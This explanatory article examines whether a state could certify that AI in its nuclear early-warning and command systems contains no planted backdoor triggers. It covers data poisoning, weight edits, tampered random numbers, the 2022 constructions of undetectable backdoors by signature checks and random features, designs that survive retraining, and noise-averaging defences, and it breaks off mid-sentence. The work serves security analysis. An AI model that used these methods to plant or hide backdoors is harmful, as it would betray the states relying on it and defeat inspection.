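# Can a state certify that its deterrent AI contains no planted triggers?

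## What a planted trigger is, and what certifying its absence would require

A planted trigger is a secret input that makes a neural network do what an attacker chose, while the network behaves normally on everything else. A trigger in a photo-sorting program is a nuisance, but one in a network that helps carry out a state's nuclear retaliation could let a rival switch that retaliation off. The state would see nothing wrong until the rival used the trigger, so it would want someone to certify that the system contains none. What an inspector could truthfully certify depends on how triggers work, who might have planted one, and what there is to inspect.

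### How a network can hide a trigger

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a satellite image, and the output a single score for how likely the image is to show a missile launch. Layers of small units connect the two. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on whatever exceeds a threshold. The weights determine what the network computes, but programmers don't write them. They start out random. A training program then feeds the network examples with known answers, measures how far off the outputs are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many millions of times. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from a US think tank, say that networks with many such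 layers have driven recent gains in recognising complex patterns, from objects in images to acoustic and electromagnetic signatures. A large network has billions of weights, stored in a file as a long list of numbers.

A backdoor is a mechanism hidden among those numbers that detects the trigger and changes the output. It can be as small as one unit. Suppose that 64 of the network's inputs are bits and that the attacker has picked a secret pattern for them, with 30 ones and 34 zeros. He adds a unit with a weight of +1 on each input where the pattern has a one and −1 on each input where it has a zero. The unit's sum is 30 if the input matches the pattern exactly, and 29 or less otherwise. With a threshold of 29.5, the unit therefore stays at zero for every input except the secret pattern. A very large weight on the unit's output lets it determine the network's answer when that pattern appears,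 whatever the other units compute. For the other 2⁶⁴ − 1 patterns, about 18 quintillion, the network gives exactly the answers it would have given without the extra unit.

An inspector with white-box access, who can read the architecture and all the weights, would probably catch this crude version, since 64 weights of equal size look odd and their signs reveal the secret. An inspector with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and read outputs, would almost certainly miss it. Real attackers have no reason to use such a crude design, and cryptographers proved in 2022 that, under certain standard assumptions, some backdoors escape every feasible inspection, even one that includes the weights.

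A trigger can be a property of an input, such as a date, a phrase or a mark in the corner of an image, rather than a fixed string of bits. In more sophisticated designs, the attacker holds a secret, called a backdoor key, that lets him slightly alter any ordinary input so that it activates the backdoor.

A backdoor differs from an ordinary error mainly in who knows about it. Training accidentally leaves ordinary errors in every network, and they turn up at moments unrelated to the owner's needs. A rival who plants a backdoor knows which input causes the failure and can choose when to send it. Attackers can also search for the weaknesses that training left by accident and craft inputs, called adversarial examples, to exploit them. A network that nobody has tampered with can still have many such weaknesses, so even a perfect certificate that it contains no planted triggers would not rule out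 this kind of attack.

A backdoor resembles an older threat, the logic bomb, which is malicious code that lies dormant until some condition is met. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares logic bombs with military models that behave one way under observation and another in operation. The comparison is fair, except that a backdoor in a network is harder to find. A patient reviewer can find and understand a logic bomb in ordinary software because it is a line of code, and a network has no such line.

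### Who could plant one

Four kinds of attacker matter, and they need very different degrees of access.

- A data poisoner can add examples to the training data and touch nothing else. He might slip in some launch images that carry a faint mark and label them "no launch". Training does the rest: the network learns that the mark means no launch.
- The trainer runs the whole process and chooses the data, the code and the final weights. Whatever backdoor is possible at all, the trainer can build it.
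- Someone who edits the finished weights needs only access to the file, at any point between the end of training and the latest software update. The extra unit described above is an edit of this kind.
- Someone who controls the random numbers can do harm in a way that is easy to overlook. Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and to shuffle the examples. An attacker who supplies these numbers, while everyone else takes them for chance, can steer the result even though the data and the code would pass review.

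*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, lists poisoned training data and tampered code as ways to embed backdoors in nuclear command systems. It adds that such exploits can spread unnoticed because large models are opaque.

Ruling out one of these attackers does not rule out the others. For example, a digital fingerprint of the weights file can show that the file now running is the one that left the training centre, which rules out later editing, but it doesn't help detect a trigger planted by the trainer.

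The trainer may well be a company. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that private firms lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons. Help Net Security lists partnerships between Anduril and OpenAI, Palantir and Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin and Meta to put advanced models into military tools. A state that buys from such a partnership has to worry about every employee with access to the weights and every outside source of training data. A warhead laboratory also has to worry about insiders, but it does not get its plutonium from unknown sources.

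### Deterrent AI today

Deterrent AI means an AI system that must work for a state to carry out its threat of retaliation. Whether a system qualifies depends on the state's war plan. A network that detects missile launches is part of the deterrent for a state that plans to fire before the enemy's missiles land, because its leaders may have only minutes to decide. A state that would retaliate days later from submarines depends on the network far less.

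No nuclear-armed state has publicly handed the launch decision to an AI system, and the stated policies oppose doing so. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said in its 2025 posture statement, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, that a human will stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, provides that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision takes positive human action. Presidents Biden and Xi reached a nonbinding agreement to similar effect in November 2024.

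Broader commitments have met more opposition. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a 2025 vote on a text demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that integrate AI. It passed by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea, six of the nine nuclear-armed states, voted against it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already committed themselves to human control in a 2022 working paper, as Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, so the opposition should not be read as a wish to automate.

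Accounts conflict on whether AI is already used in nuclear command for tasks below the launch decision. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he thinks it is almost certain to enter neighbouring systems. In the same month, Mishra and Reiner wrote that nuclear command already uses narrow AI tools in supporting roles such as monitoring, detection and predictive maintenance. The Federation of American Scientists also reports that early-warning sensors use simpler forms of AI.

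Much of this disagreement is probably about the word "AI". Mishra and Reiner count as AI rule-based software that identifies a missile's launch and trajectory and passes the finding to human operators. Programmers wrote those rules, so the software has no learned weights, and a trigger in it would be an old-fashioned logic bomb. They also cite Pathfinder, a tool at the North American air defence command that fuses data from more than 300 sensors. Anyone worried about triggers needs to know which of these components contain a trained network, but little public information shows this.

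Plans for AI in early warning are clearer than its present use. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes US early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data. She reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. She also describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. This example is worrying because a rival who had planted a trigger would want the software to dismiss a real missile as a false track.

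Accounts differ on how fast AI is entering nuclear systems. In June 2026 The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* used contracting records and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering the systems that predict nuclear launches. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed the same month for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, said that the Pentagon was prioritizing AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work over nuclear uses, although it was putting some effort into the cybersecurity of nuclear command.

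An AI that runs the deterrent itself is still a prospect, but it has a partial precedent in the Soviet system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. That system monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) regard full automation by a country like Russia as a real possibility and note that two American writers have called for a US dead hand.

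### Always and never

The owner of a deterrent needs it to always work when the proper authority orders it to, and never to act otherwise. These demands conflict, because every extra confirmation that guards against an unordered launch also adds a way for an ordered launch to fail.

A backdoor's payload is what it makes the system do once the trigger arrives, and each demand has a payload that would defeat it. A payload of silence defeats "always" because the warning network reports no attack during a real one, or the communications system loses the order. A payload of unordered action defeats "never" because the warning network reports an attack that is not happening, or the communications system passes on an order that nobody gave. A rival planning a first strike would want silence. Unordered action looks less attractive to that rival, who would presumably be the target, but it might appeal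 to a third party who wanted the other two at war.

Keeping a human in the loop helps much more against a payload that raises a false alarm than against one that silences a real one. Fujimoto and Benz recount the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when satellites reported five American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. If a system suppresses a real alarm, an officer in Petrov's position has nothing to question. A sound warning system is also silent on ordinary days, so a sabotaged one looks the same throughout peacetime. Public promises of human control concern the decision to launch, so they do little about the silence payload. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative raised a related concern in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*,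 writing that it is unclear what meaningful human control amounts to when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments.

### Four things a certificate could assert

An inspector who signs off a model as free of triggers could mean any of the following:

1. No trigger exists.
2. A named method looked for triggers and found none.
3. The probability that a trigger is present is below some number *p*.
4. Any trigger that is present would have no effect.

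Certifying that a model contains no trigger means ruling one out for every possible input. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different inputs, so nobody could check them one at a time. A mathematical proof could in principle cover them all at once, but someone would first have to specify the correct output for every input, and a state that could do that would have little need for a neural network.

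A state can establish that a named method found no triggers much more easily than it can establish that none exist. The value of that finding depends on the share of planted triggers the method catches. Testers can measure this share only on backdoors they know about, usually ones they planted themselves. A rival who has read about the method can test his own backdoor against it before delivery.

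A planner would most like to know the probability that a model that passes inspection still contains a trigger. Calculating it requires the method's detection rate and an estimate of how likely tampering was before anyone looked. Suppose the owner puts the chance of tampering at 10%, and the method catches 90% of backdoors and never flags a clean model. Of 1,000 such models, 100 contain a backdoor. The method misses 10 of those and passes the 900 clean ones, so a model that passes has a 10 in 910 chance, or about 1.1%, of containing a trigger. The probability that remains after every available check is called the residual doubt. The arithmetic is correct, but both inputs are uncertain. If the rival built the backdoor to escape this particular method, the chance of detecting it is close to zero and the residual doubt is still about 10%.

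The claim that a trigger would have no effect is about the safeguards around the model, and it leaves open whether the model contains a trigger. A filter might alter every input just enough to spoil any trigger in it, or a second system, built separately, might do the same job as the model. That could well be enough for deterrence. The inspector then has to show that the filter spoils whatever trigger a rival might have chosen, including kinds that nobody has published, or that the same attacker did not reach both systems.

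States certify weapons they cannot fully test. The US Energy Department and the Pentagon vouch for the safety and reliability of the nuclear arsenal every year, as Military Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports, although the last US explosive test took place in 1992. At least one past warhead certification was badly wrong. But a warhead is a physical object that inspectors can take apart and weigh, and they can measure what it emits.

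Arms-control inspectors have relied on physical measurements for decades. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, and the two were hard to tell apart from the outside. Their warheads differed, so inspectors used a detector to distinguish the missiles by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, conclude from this case that such methods depend on physical measurements that trained experts can independently validate against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent that would reveal a harmful outcome in advance.

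The 64-bit example shows why. Plutonium emits neutrons regardless of its owner's wishes, but a backdoored network can have the same number of weights and the same file size as a clean one, run on the same chips and draw the same power. Only the values of the weights differ, and those differ between clean networks too. The computing power used in training does leave a physical footprint, which Help Net Security mentions as a possible starting point for monitoring. An inspector could find out from it how much training took place, but very little about what the network learned.

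Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to build the missing tool by working out, part by part, what a network computes. Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods are not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that AI experts would generally accept. A certificate meant to convince a suspicious rival would have to meet an even higher standard.

### What testing alone gives

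With so little to measure, the obvious course is to run the model on a great many inputs and see whether it ever misbehaves. Statisticians can say exactly what a clean run of tests is worth. Suppose the model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and the tester draws inputs at random. The chance that one test comes out clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

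(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. If *n* tests show no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. A million clean tests give a bound of about 3 in a million.

That is respectable for most purposes, but engineers of flight-critical software found its limits long ago. The usual target for a system whose failure would bring down an airliner is no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of faultless testing, or roughly 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*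 (1993), and also ruled out two apparent shortcuts. Extrapolating from the rate at which engineers find and fix bugs cannot establish such low failure rates with any confidence. Running several independently written versions and taking a vote would help if the versions failed independently, but showing that they do takes as much testing as before.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. They asked what a rational observer should believe after watching a program run for *t* hours without a failure. If the observer started with no particular view about the failure rate, the chance that the program survives a further *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). When *s* equals *t*, that chance is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give an even chance of another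 thousand, far short of a billion. An observer who ends up believing the program will last a billion hours must have almost believed it beforehand, on other grounds.

Neural networks are quick to test, but speed alone does not solve this problem. A network that takes a thousandth of a second per input, copied onto a thousand processors, gets through three billion inputs in 50 minutes. That speed helps with ordinary errors, and an owner should use it. But the rule of three holds only if the test inputs resemble the ones the system will meet in use. Nobody has a recording of a large nuclear attack, so the test attacks have to be simulated, and the bound is then guaranteed only for the simulated world. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that earlier safety reviews assumed technologies could be adequately tested and validated, and that this assumption may no longer hold.

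A deliberately chosen trigger poses a different problem, which no improvement in the simulations would solve. The network with the one added unit fails on random 64-bit patterns at a rate of 1 in 18 quintillion. This is below the bound of 3 in a million, so the test report on it would be correct. But the bound describes how often the network fails when inputs arrive by chance. The rival knows the trigger pattern and can send it deliberately, and the network will then fail with certainty.

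At a billion tests a second, a tester would need about 585 years to try every 64-bit value, and would find the secret pattern after about 292 years on average. This assumes that the tester already knows which 64 bits of the input to vary. Making the pattern ten bits longer takes the attacker no extra effort and raises the average to about 300,000 years.

The million clean tests had a chance of about 5 in 100 trillion of hitting the trigger. A backdoored model was therefore almost exactly as likely to pass as a clean one, and an owner who put the chance of tampering at 10% before the tests should still put it at 10% afterwards. Some triggers are easier to find. If any yellow square in a corner of the image sets off the backdoor, testers who try simple shapes and colours may well find it, and attackers who can only poison data cannot always use the trigger they want. But the attacker chooses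 the trigger, so an owner with only black-box access has to assume it is well hidden. The owner can learn more only by reading the weights or by controlling how they are produced.

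## A backdoor that no feasible inspection can find: the 2022 proof

An inspector who can read the weights would probably spot the crude 64-bit backdoor and learn its secret pattern. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to plant a backdoor in a simple kind of network so that even the full weights and the training data do not reveal it. They also showed how to add to any classifier a backdoor that nobody with black-box access can detect. Both proofs depend on unproven assumptions, but modern cryptography depends on them too.

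### What "undetectable" means here

Earlier researchers tended to call a backdoor undetectable if it got past the detection methods of the day, and a new method would often catch it a year later. Goldwasser and colleagues replaced this loose usage with a definition built from three procedures:

- *Train* is the honest procedure. It takes the training data and returns a classifier.
- *Backdoor* takes the same data and returns a classifier together with a backdoor key.
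- *Activate* takes any ordinary input and the key, and returns a slightly altered input on which the backdoored classifier gives the opposite answer. The alteration has to stay within a limit fixed in advance, such as a maximum number of changed pixels.

To see when such a backdoor counts as undetectable, imagine a referee who tosses a coin. On heads he runs *Train*, on tails he runs *Backdoor*, and he hands the resulting model to an inspector, who must say which it was. Pure guessing succeeds half the time. The backdoor is undetectable if no feasible test *A* does noticeably better than guessing, which the paper writes as

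|Pr[*A* accepts a clean model] − Pr[*A* accepts a backdoored model]| ≤ *n*^(−ω(1))

The number *n* sets the level of security, much as the length of a password does. The right-hand side is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², or one over any other fixed power of *n*. "Feasible" means that *A*'s running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A backdoor that meets this standard is black-box or white-box undetectable, depending on which kind of access *A* has.

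This definition covers every feasible test, including those that nobody has invented yet. A backdoored model must therefore be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, since otherwise an ordinary accuracy test would tell them apart. The definition is also always relative to a particular honest training procedure, so an inspector who does not know that procedure has nothing to compare the model with.

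### A signature check beside the classifier

The backdoor that works for any classifier uses a digital signature, a standard tool for proving who wrote a message. The signer generates two linked keys, a signing key that she keeps secret and a verification key that she can publish. With the signing key she can compute a signature for any message, which is a string of bits that depends on both the message and the key. Anyone with the verification key can check that the signature fits the message. In a secure scheme, nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after collecting valid signatures on many other messages they chose.

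Signatures exist if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The familiar candidate is multiplication. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a feasible way to get the primes back from the product on an ordinary computer. No one has proved that any function is one-way. The evidence is that capable people have tried for decades to reverse the candidates and failed.

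To build the backdoor, the attacker treats every input as if it had three parts. Most of the input is the message *w*. One bit, *y*, states the answer he wants. A few hundred further bits, σ, are where a signature could go. In an image, *y* and σ can be the last binary digits of some pixels' brightness values, which nobody would notice. He then places a signature check beside the classifier and connects the two by a simple rule:

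- if σ is a valid signature on (*w*, *y*), output the answer that *y* asks for;
- otherwise, output whatever the original classifier outputs.

The backdoor key is the signing key. To trigger the model on any image, the attacker sets *y*, signs, and writes the signature into the last digits. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, so in an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels he would change at most 513 of the million pixels, each by one shade out of 256.

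An honest image is extremely unlikely to contain a valid signature, so in practice the backdoored model and the original agree on every input a tester submits. The theorem also shows that nobody without the signing key can feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ, because any such input would contain a forged signature. This holds even for an inspector who reads all the weights. They contain only the verification key, which is safe to publish, whereas the weights of the 64-bit unit contain the trigger itself. Forging an Ed25519 signature by the best known method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or roughly 11 trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. A large quantum computer could break Ed25519, so a careful attacker would choose a scheme believed to resist quantum computers, of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues use in an appendix.

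An outsider who records a triggering image can replay it, but he can't learn from it how to make another, just as studying old digital signatures doesn't let him forge one on a new message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

To dismiss the result, a state would have to doubt that one-way functions exist. That would be awkward for a nuclear power, because without one-way functions no digital signature is secure, including those that authenticate its own software updates, and most of its encryption would fail too.

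The backdoor's weak point is that its checking circuit has to be somewhere in the code or the network. In the simplest version, it could be a separate piece of Python code with an "if" in it, as Michael Kim, one of the four authors, told Quanta Magazine (*In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*). Any reviewer would notice that. But an attacker can rewrite the whole check as ordinary-looking units and weights, because a single network unit can do the work of a logic gate. For example, a unit with two inputs, a weight of 1 on each and a threshold of 2 switches on only when both inputs are on. The appendix gives a version that needs only four layers, so adding it to a larger network would not make the network any deeper. However, that version uses sine functions and whole-number weights, which would look odd inside a trained network, and Goldwasser and colleagues say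 they could not prove it would escape a white-box inspection. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues later took up the problem of hiding backdoors from inspectors who have the weights, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*.

An inspector who found a signature check in a missile-warning network could not produce an input that makes the network misbehave. She should still reject the network, because an honest trainer has no reason to include a signature check.

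### Tampering only with the random numbers

The other construction leaves no circuit to find. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, a design that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. Such a network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has a list of weights *g*, one for each number in the input, and an offset *b*. On an input *x* it outputs

cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*))

where *g*·*x* means multiplying each input number by its weight and adding up the results. The final layer takes a weighted sum of all these cosines and answers yes or no according to whether the sum is positive or negative. Training adjusts only the final layer. The weights *g* are random numbers from a bell curve, and they stay exactly as the trainer first drew them.

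The attacker tampers with those random numbers and with nothing else. He picks a secret list of numbers *k*, mostly zeros, as his backdoor key. He then draws each *g* so that it looks random but *g*·*k* comes out very close to a half-integer, such as −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. After that he follows the honest procedure to the letter, on the data the owner supplied. To trigger the finished network he adds *k* to the input. Each hidden unit then computes

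cos(2π(*g*·(*x* + *k*) + *b*)) = cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*) + 2π(*g*·*k*)) ≈ −cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*))

because 2π times a half-integer is an odd number of half-turns, and an odd number of half-turns reverses the sign of a cosine. Every hidden unit changes sign, so their weighted sum changes sign too, and the network gives the opposite answer. The only possible exceptions are inputs on which the sum was almost exactly zero to begin with, and the proof assumes that training avoids these.

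Weights with this regularity don't look suspicious. To see why, picture each list *g* as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the input has numbers. An honest trainer's points form a round, fuzzy cloud. The attacker's points lie on a stack of thin parallel slabs, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. The slabs look like stripes when seen exactly edge-on, but from other directions they blur into the same round cloud.

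Finding the right direction by trial and error is hopeless. Suppose the key has 1,000 nonzero entries. The paper's recipe then gives it a length of about 63, and the slabs lie 1/63 of the cloud's standard deviation apart. Looking half a degree off the right direction blurs out more than 99% of the pattern, so an inspector gets almost no hint that she is close. In 1,000 dimensions, less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ of all directions are within half a degree of the right one. She would also have to work out which 1,000 of the input numbers the key involves.

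An algorithm could still be much faster than trial and error, and ruling that out takes a proof. The proof connects the pancakes to lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points made by starting at zero and adding whole-number multiples of a few basic arrows. The problem is to find another grid point close to zero, given the arrows. This is easy in two dimensions, but in many hundreds of dimensions nobody knows a feasible method, even with a quantum computer and even if the point only has to be roughly the closest.

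The argument then runs backwards:

1. Suppose someone had a feasible program that told backdoored networks from clean ones.
2. Give her a set of random-looking lists and don't tell her whether they come from the round cloud or from the pancakes. She can train the final layer on top of them herself, since that part of the procedure is the same in both cases, and run her program on the resulting network. Her program therefore also tells pancakes from clouds.
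3. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang had already proved in 2021 that any feasible way of telling these apart would yield a feasible quantum algorithm for finding short arrows in every lattice, including the hardest ones.
4. So if that lattice problem is hard, her program cannot exist.

This assumption is more specific than the existence of one-way functions, so it is a little riskier. But governments rely on it as well. The encryption standards that the United States adopted in 2024 to withstand quantum computers rest mainly on closely related lattice problems.

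The inspector in this proof sees all the weights, the training data, and even the random numbers that the attacker used. Unlimited computing power would reveal the pancakes, so the backdoor is computationally undetectable but not statistically undetectable. Several standard detection tools look for a direction in which the numbers spread out unusually far. They fail because the pancakes are so thin and so closely stacked that the spread along the secret direction is almost the same as in every other direction.

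Proof that the trainer used the right data and code would not rule this backdoor out, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a precedent from cryptography, a random-number generator called Dual EC DRBG that the US standards agency had approved. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept a key for predicting its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the US National Security Agency had kept such a key.

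The random-feature backdoor remained mostly theoretical for four years. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) then built it in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using numpy and scipy, two free Python libraries that many students use. (Michael Collins gives an address at the National Security Agency.) They compared the weights and behaviour of backdoored and clean models, using keys that involved different shares of the input, and found no detectable difference. This is weak evidence of undetectability, because they ran only a few standard tests, which should fail if the theorem holds, and did not attempt to reproduce the lattice argument. Their work is better evidence about the attacker, who apparently needs no special cryptographic software.

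Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the common kind that pass on a positive sum and otherwise output zero. The attacker makes the random weights vary slightly more along one secret direction, and a trigger along that direction raises the output. Its undetectability depends on a different unproven assumption, that no feasible method can find a fairly small group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random social network. The trigger can push the answer only one way, which is enough for a rival who always wants "no launch".

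### A key that outsiders can copy, or do without

The random-feature key is easier for others to recover than a signing key because the attacker triggers every input by adding the same list *k*. Anyone who obtains one triggering input and the original input can subtract the original to get *k*, then use it to trigger the network on any input. A rival who tried the trigger on the live system would risk revealing the key to the owner, who could then screen for it, or to a third state.

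Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, noted that the 2022 paper does not address whether people without the key could do just as well as the key holder. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the key holder with the best feasible outsider, and a strength above one means the key confers an advantage. For the lattice-based key the strength is below one, so outsiders can outperform the person who planted the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this point to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

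By a rough calculation, adding a random list of numbers with a total length of 1 to the input shifts *g*·*x* in each hidden unit by a random amount, typically about 1, which is one full cycle of the cosine. The units' outputs are then practically unrelated to what they were before, and the network's answer is close to a coin toss. An outsider who tries a handful of such changes will soon find one that flips the answer. That change has a length of 1, compared with 63 for the key in the example above. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their triggers were far smaller than the changes that naturally fool a classifier, but that comparison seems wrong for this kind of network.

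The observation doesn't affect the proof of undetectability, and the key holder still has one practical advantage. He knows in advance that his changes will work on almost any input, while an outsider needs a copy of the network, or at least the chance to query it, to learn which of his changes work. That difference could matter a lot for a secret military network. Still, an owner who fielded such a network would be vulnerable even if nobody had tampered with it.

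### Whether further training removes the backdoor

An owner who can't find a backdoor might try to erase it by training the network a little more. The usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts each weight according to how the error would change if that weight alone moved slightly. If moving any single weight slightly would leave the error unchanged, gradient descent leaves all the weights as they are.

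Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can modify any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The attacker runs three identical copies of the network on the same input and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the final unit outputs 1 if the three outputs add up to at least 1.5. A slight change to any one weight in a copy can alter only that copy's output, and the other two outvote it. Slight changes to the voting unit's weights don't alter the result either, because the three copies agree, so their sum is always 0 or 3 and never close to the threshold. The gradient for every weight is therefore exactly zero, and gradient descent changes nothing, whatever the measure of error or the number of steps. The new network computes the same function as the old one, is about three times the size, and has one extra layer.

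An inspector would almost certainly notice this construction, because the file contains the same block of weights three times. An attacker could disguise the repetition by shuffling the units within each copy, but the owner would still find that training changes none of the weights. Ordinary networks don't behave that way, and engineers avoid hard yes-or-no votes inside networks because they block training. The theorem also covers only updates that follow the gradient. Adding random noise to all the weights would disturb all three copies together, and the vote would no longer protect them.

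A signature backdoor survives further training less conspicuously. On every input without a valid signature, the checking circuit outputs zero, and small changes to its weights don't change that output. Gradient descent on ordinary data therefore leaves the circuit unchanged while the rest of the network trains normally. An inspector would see some weights that never change, but this also happens in ReLU networks without backdoors, where some units start outputting zero during training and never recover. The 2022 paper leaves open whether the random-feature backdoor can be made to last through further training. There is reason to doubt it, because training a modern network adjusts every layer and might erase a pattern in the initial random numbers.

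### Averaging over noisy inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues also offer a defence that does not require finding anything. Instead of running the model *h* once on an input, the owner adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and averages the outputs. About a thousand copies are enough to pin the average down to within 0.1, with 99% confidence, when outputs lie between −1 and +1. If the noise on each input number has standard deviation σ (here the amount of noise, no longer a signature), the averaged model *h̃* satisfies

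|*h̃*(*x*) − *h̃*(*x*′)| ≤ (3.84/σ) · ‖*x* − *x*′‖

where ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between two inputs, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Two inputs that lie close together relative to the noise must get nearly the same answer. The inequality needs no assumption about the model, so it holds even if an enemy built it.

The noise reduces accuracy because it blurs real differences along with planted ones. The theorem limits this loss if the correct answer changes only gradually from one input to the next. The protection doesn't depend on that condition, so an owner who isn't sure it holds can measure the averaged model's accuracy instead.

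Applying the guarantee to the signature trigger requires strong noise. Changing 513 pixels by one shade moves the image a distance of √513, or about 22.6. To be certain that this cannot lower a confident +1 to zero, the owner needs σ to be at least 3.84 × 22.6, or about 87 shades out of 256. Noise that strong would obscure most of what a satellite image shows. Much weaker noise would work against this particular trigger, because a signature is valid only if all 512 bits are right, and even a few shades of noise make the last bit of each pixel effectively random. But an attacker who expects noise can protect the signature with an error-correcting code, the technique that lets a scratched disc play, though this means changing more of the image. Goldwasser and colleagues point out this countermeasure.

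The defence therefore works only if the owner knows roughly how large the trigger can be. If the attacker learns σ before he plants the backdoor, he can make the trigger larger than σ. Larger changes are easier to notice by other means, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice them in time. Later work has looked for other ways to disable a backdoor without detecting it.

### How far the result reaches

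Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible method can detect every backdoor with black-box access, and that none can detect every backdoor with white-box access in two families of networks with a single hidden layer. Their summary, that under these assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", is too strong if read literally. An inspector can still catch many backdoors in practice, including any that a careless attacker plants, but she can't tell whether a careful attacker has planted one that she missed.

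The proofs also show only that an attacker could plant such a backdoor, not how common they are. An owner must estimate the chance of tampering from other evidence, such as what he knows about the trainer. For a random-feature network, the 2022 result implies that even a clean inspection of every weight should not change that estimate if the suspected attacker is competent.

A state is very unlikely to build its missile warning on a random-feature network, however. The networks that recognise objects in images have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Aleksander Mądry, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that cascading effects from layer to layer make it far harder to prove anything about such networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the white-box proof works only where the honest weights come from a known random distribution,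 which isn't true of an already trained network. It also reports that the 2022 paper did not test its constructions on any real architecture. Goldwasser and colleagues call the random-feature backdoor a proof of concept.

The signature construction has no such restriction. It works equally well on deep and shallow networks, and its proof covers any owner who buys a finished model and can only query it. Such an owner can rule out a backdoor planted by a competent attacker only by obtaining the weights, and even then must rely on the attacker having hidden the checking circuit badly.

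## Whether the proofs reach the networks a state would use

Since 2022, four groups have tried to extend white-box undetectability from networks with one hidden layer to deeper ones. One has a proof for deep networks that begin with an unusual random layer, and another has a proof for deliberately scrambled networks. For ordinary image classifiers, there is a disputed proof and a conjecture. None of this work covers a large language model trained in the ordinary way.

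### A secret in the first layer

The strongest result came in July 2026 from Bogdanov and colleagues. It applies to deep networks that meet three constraints:

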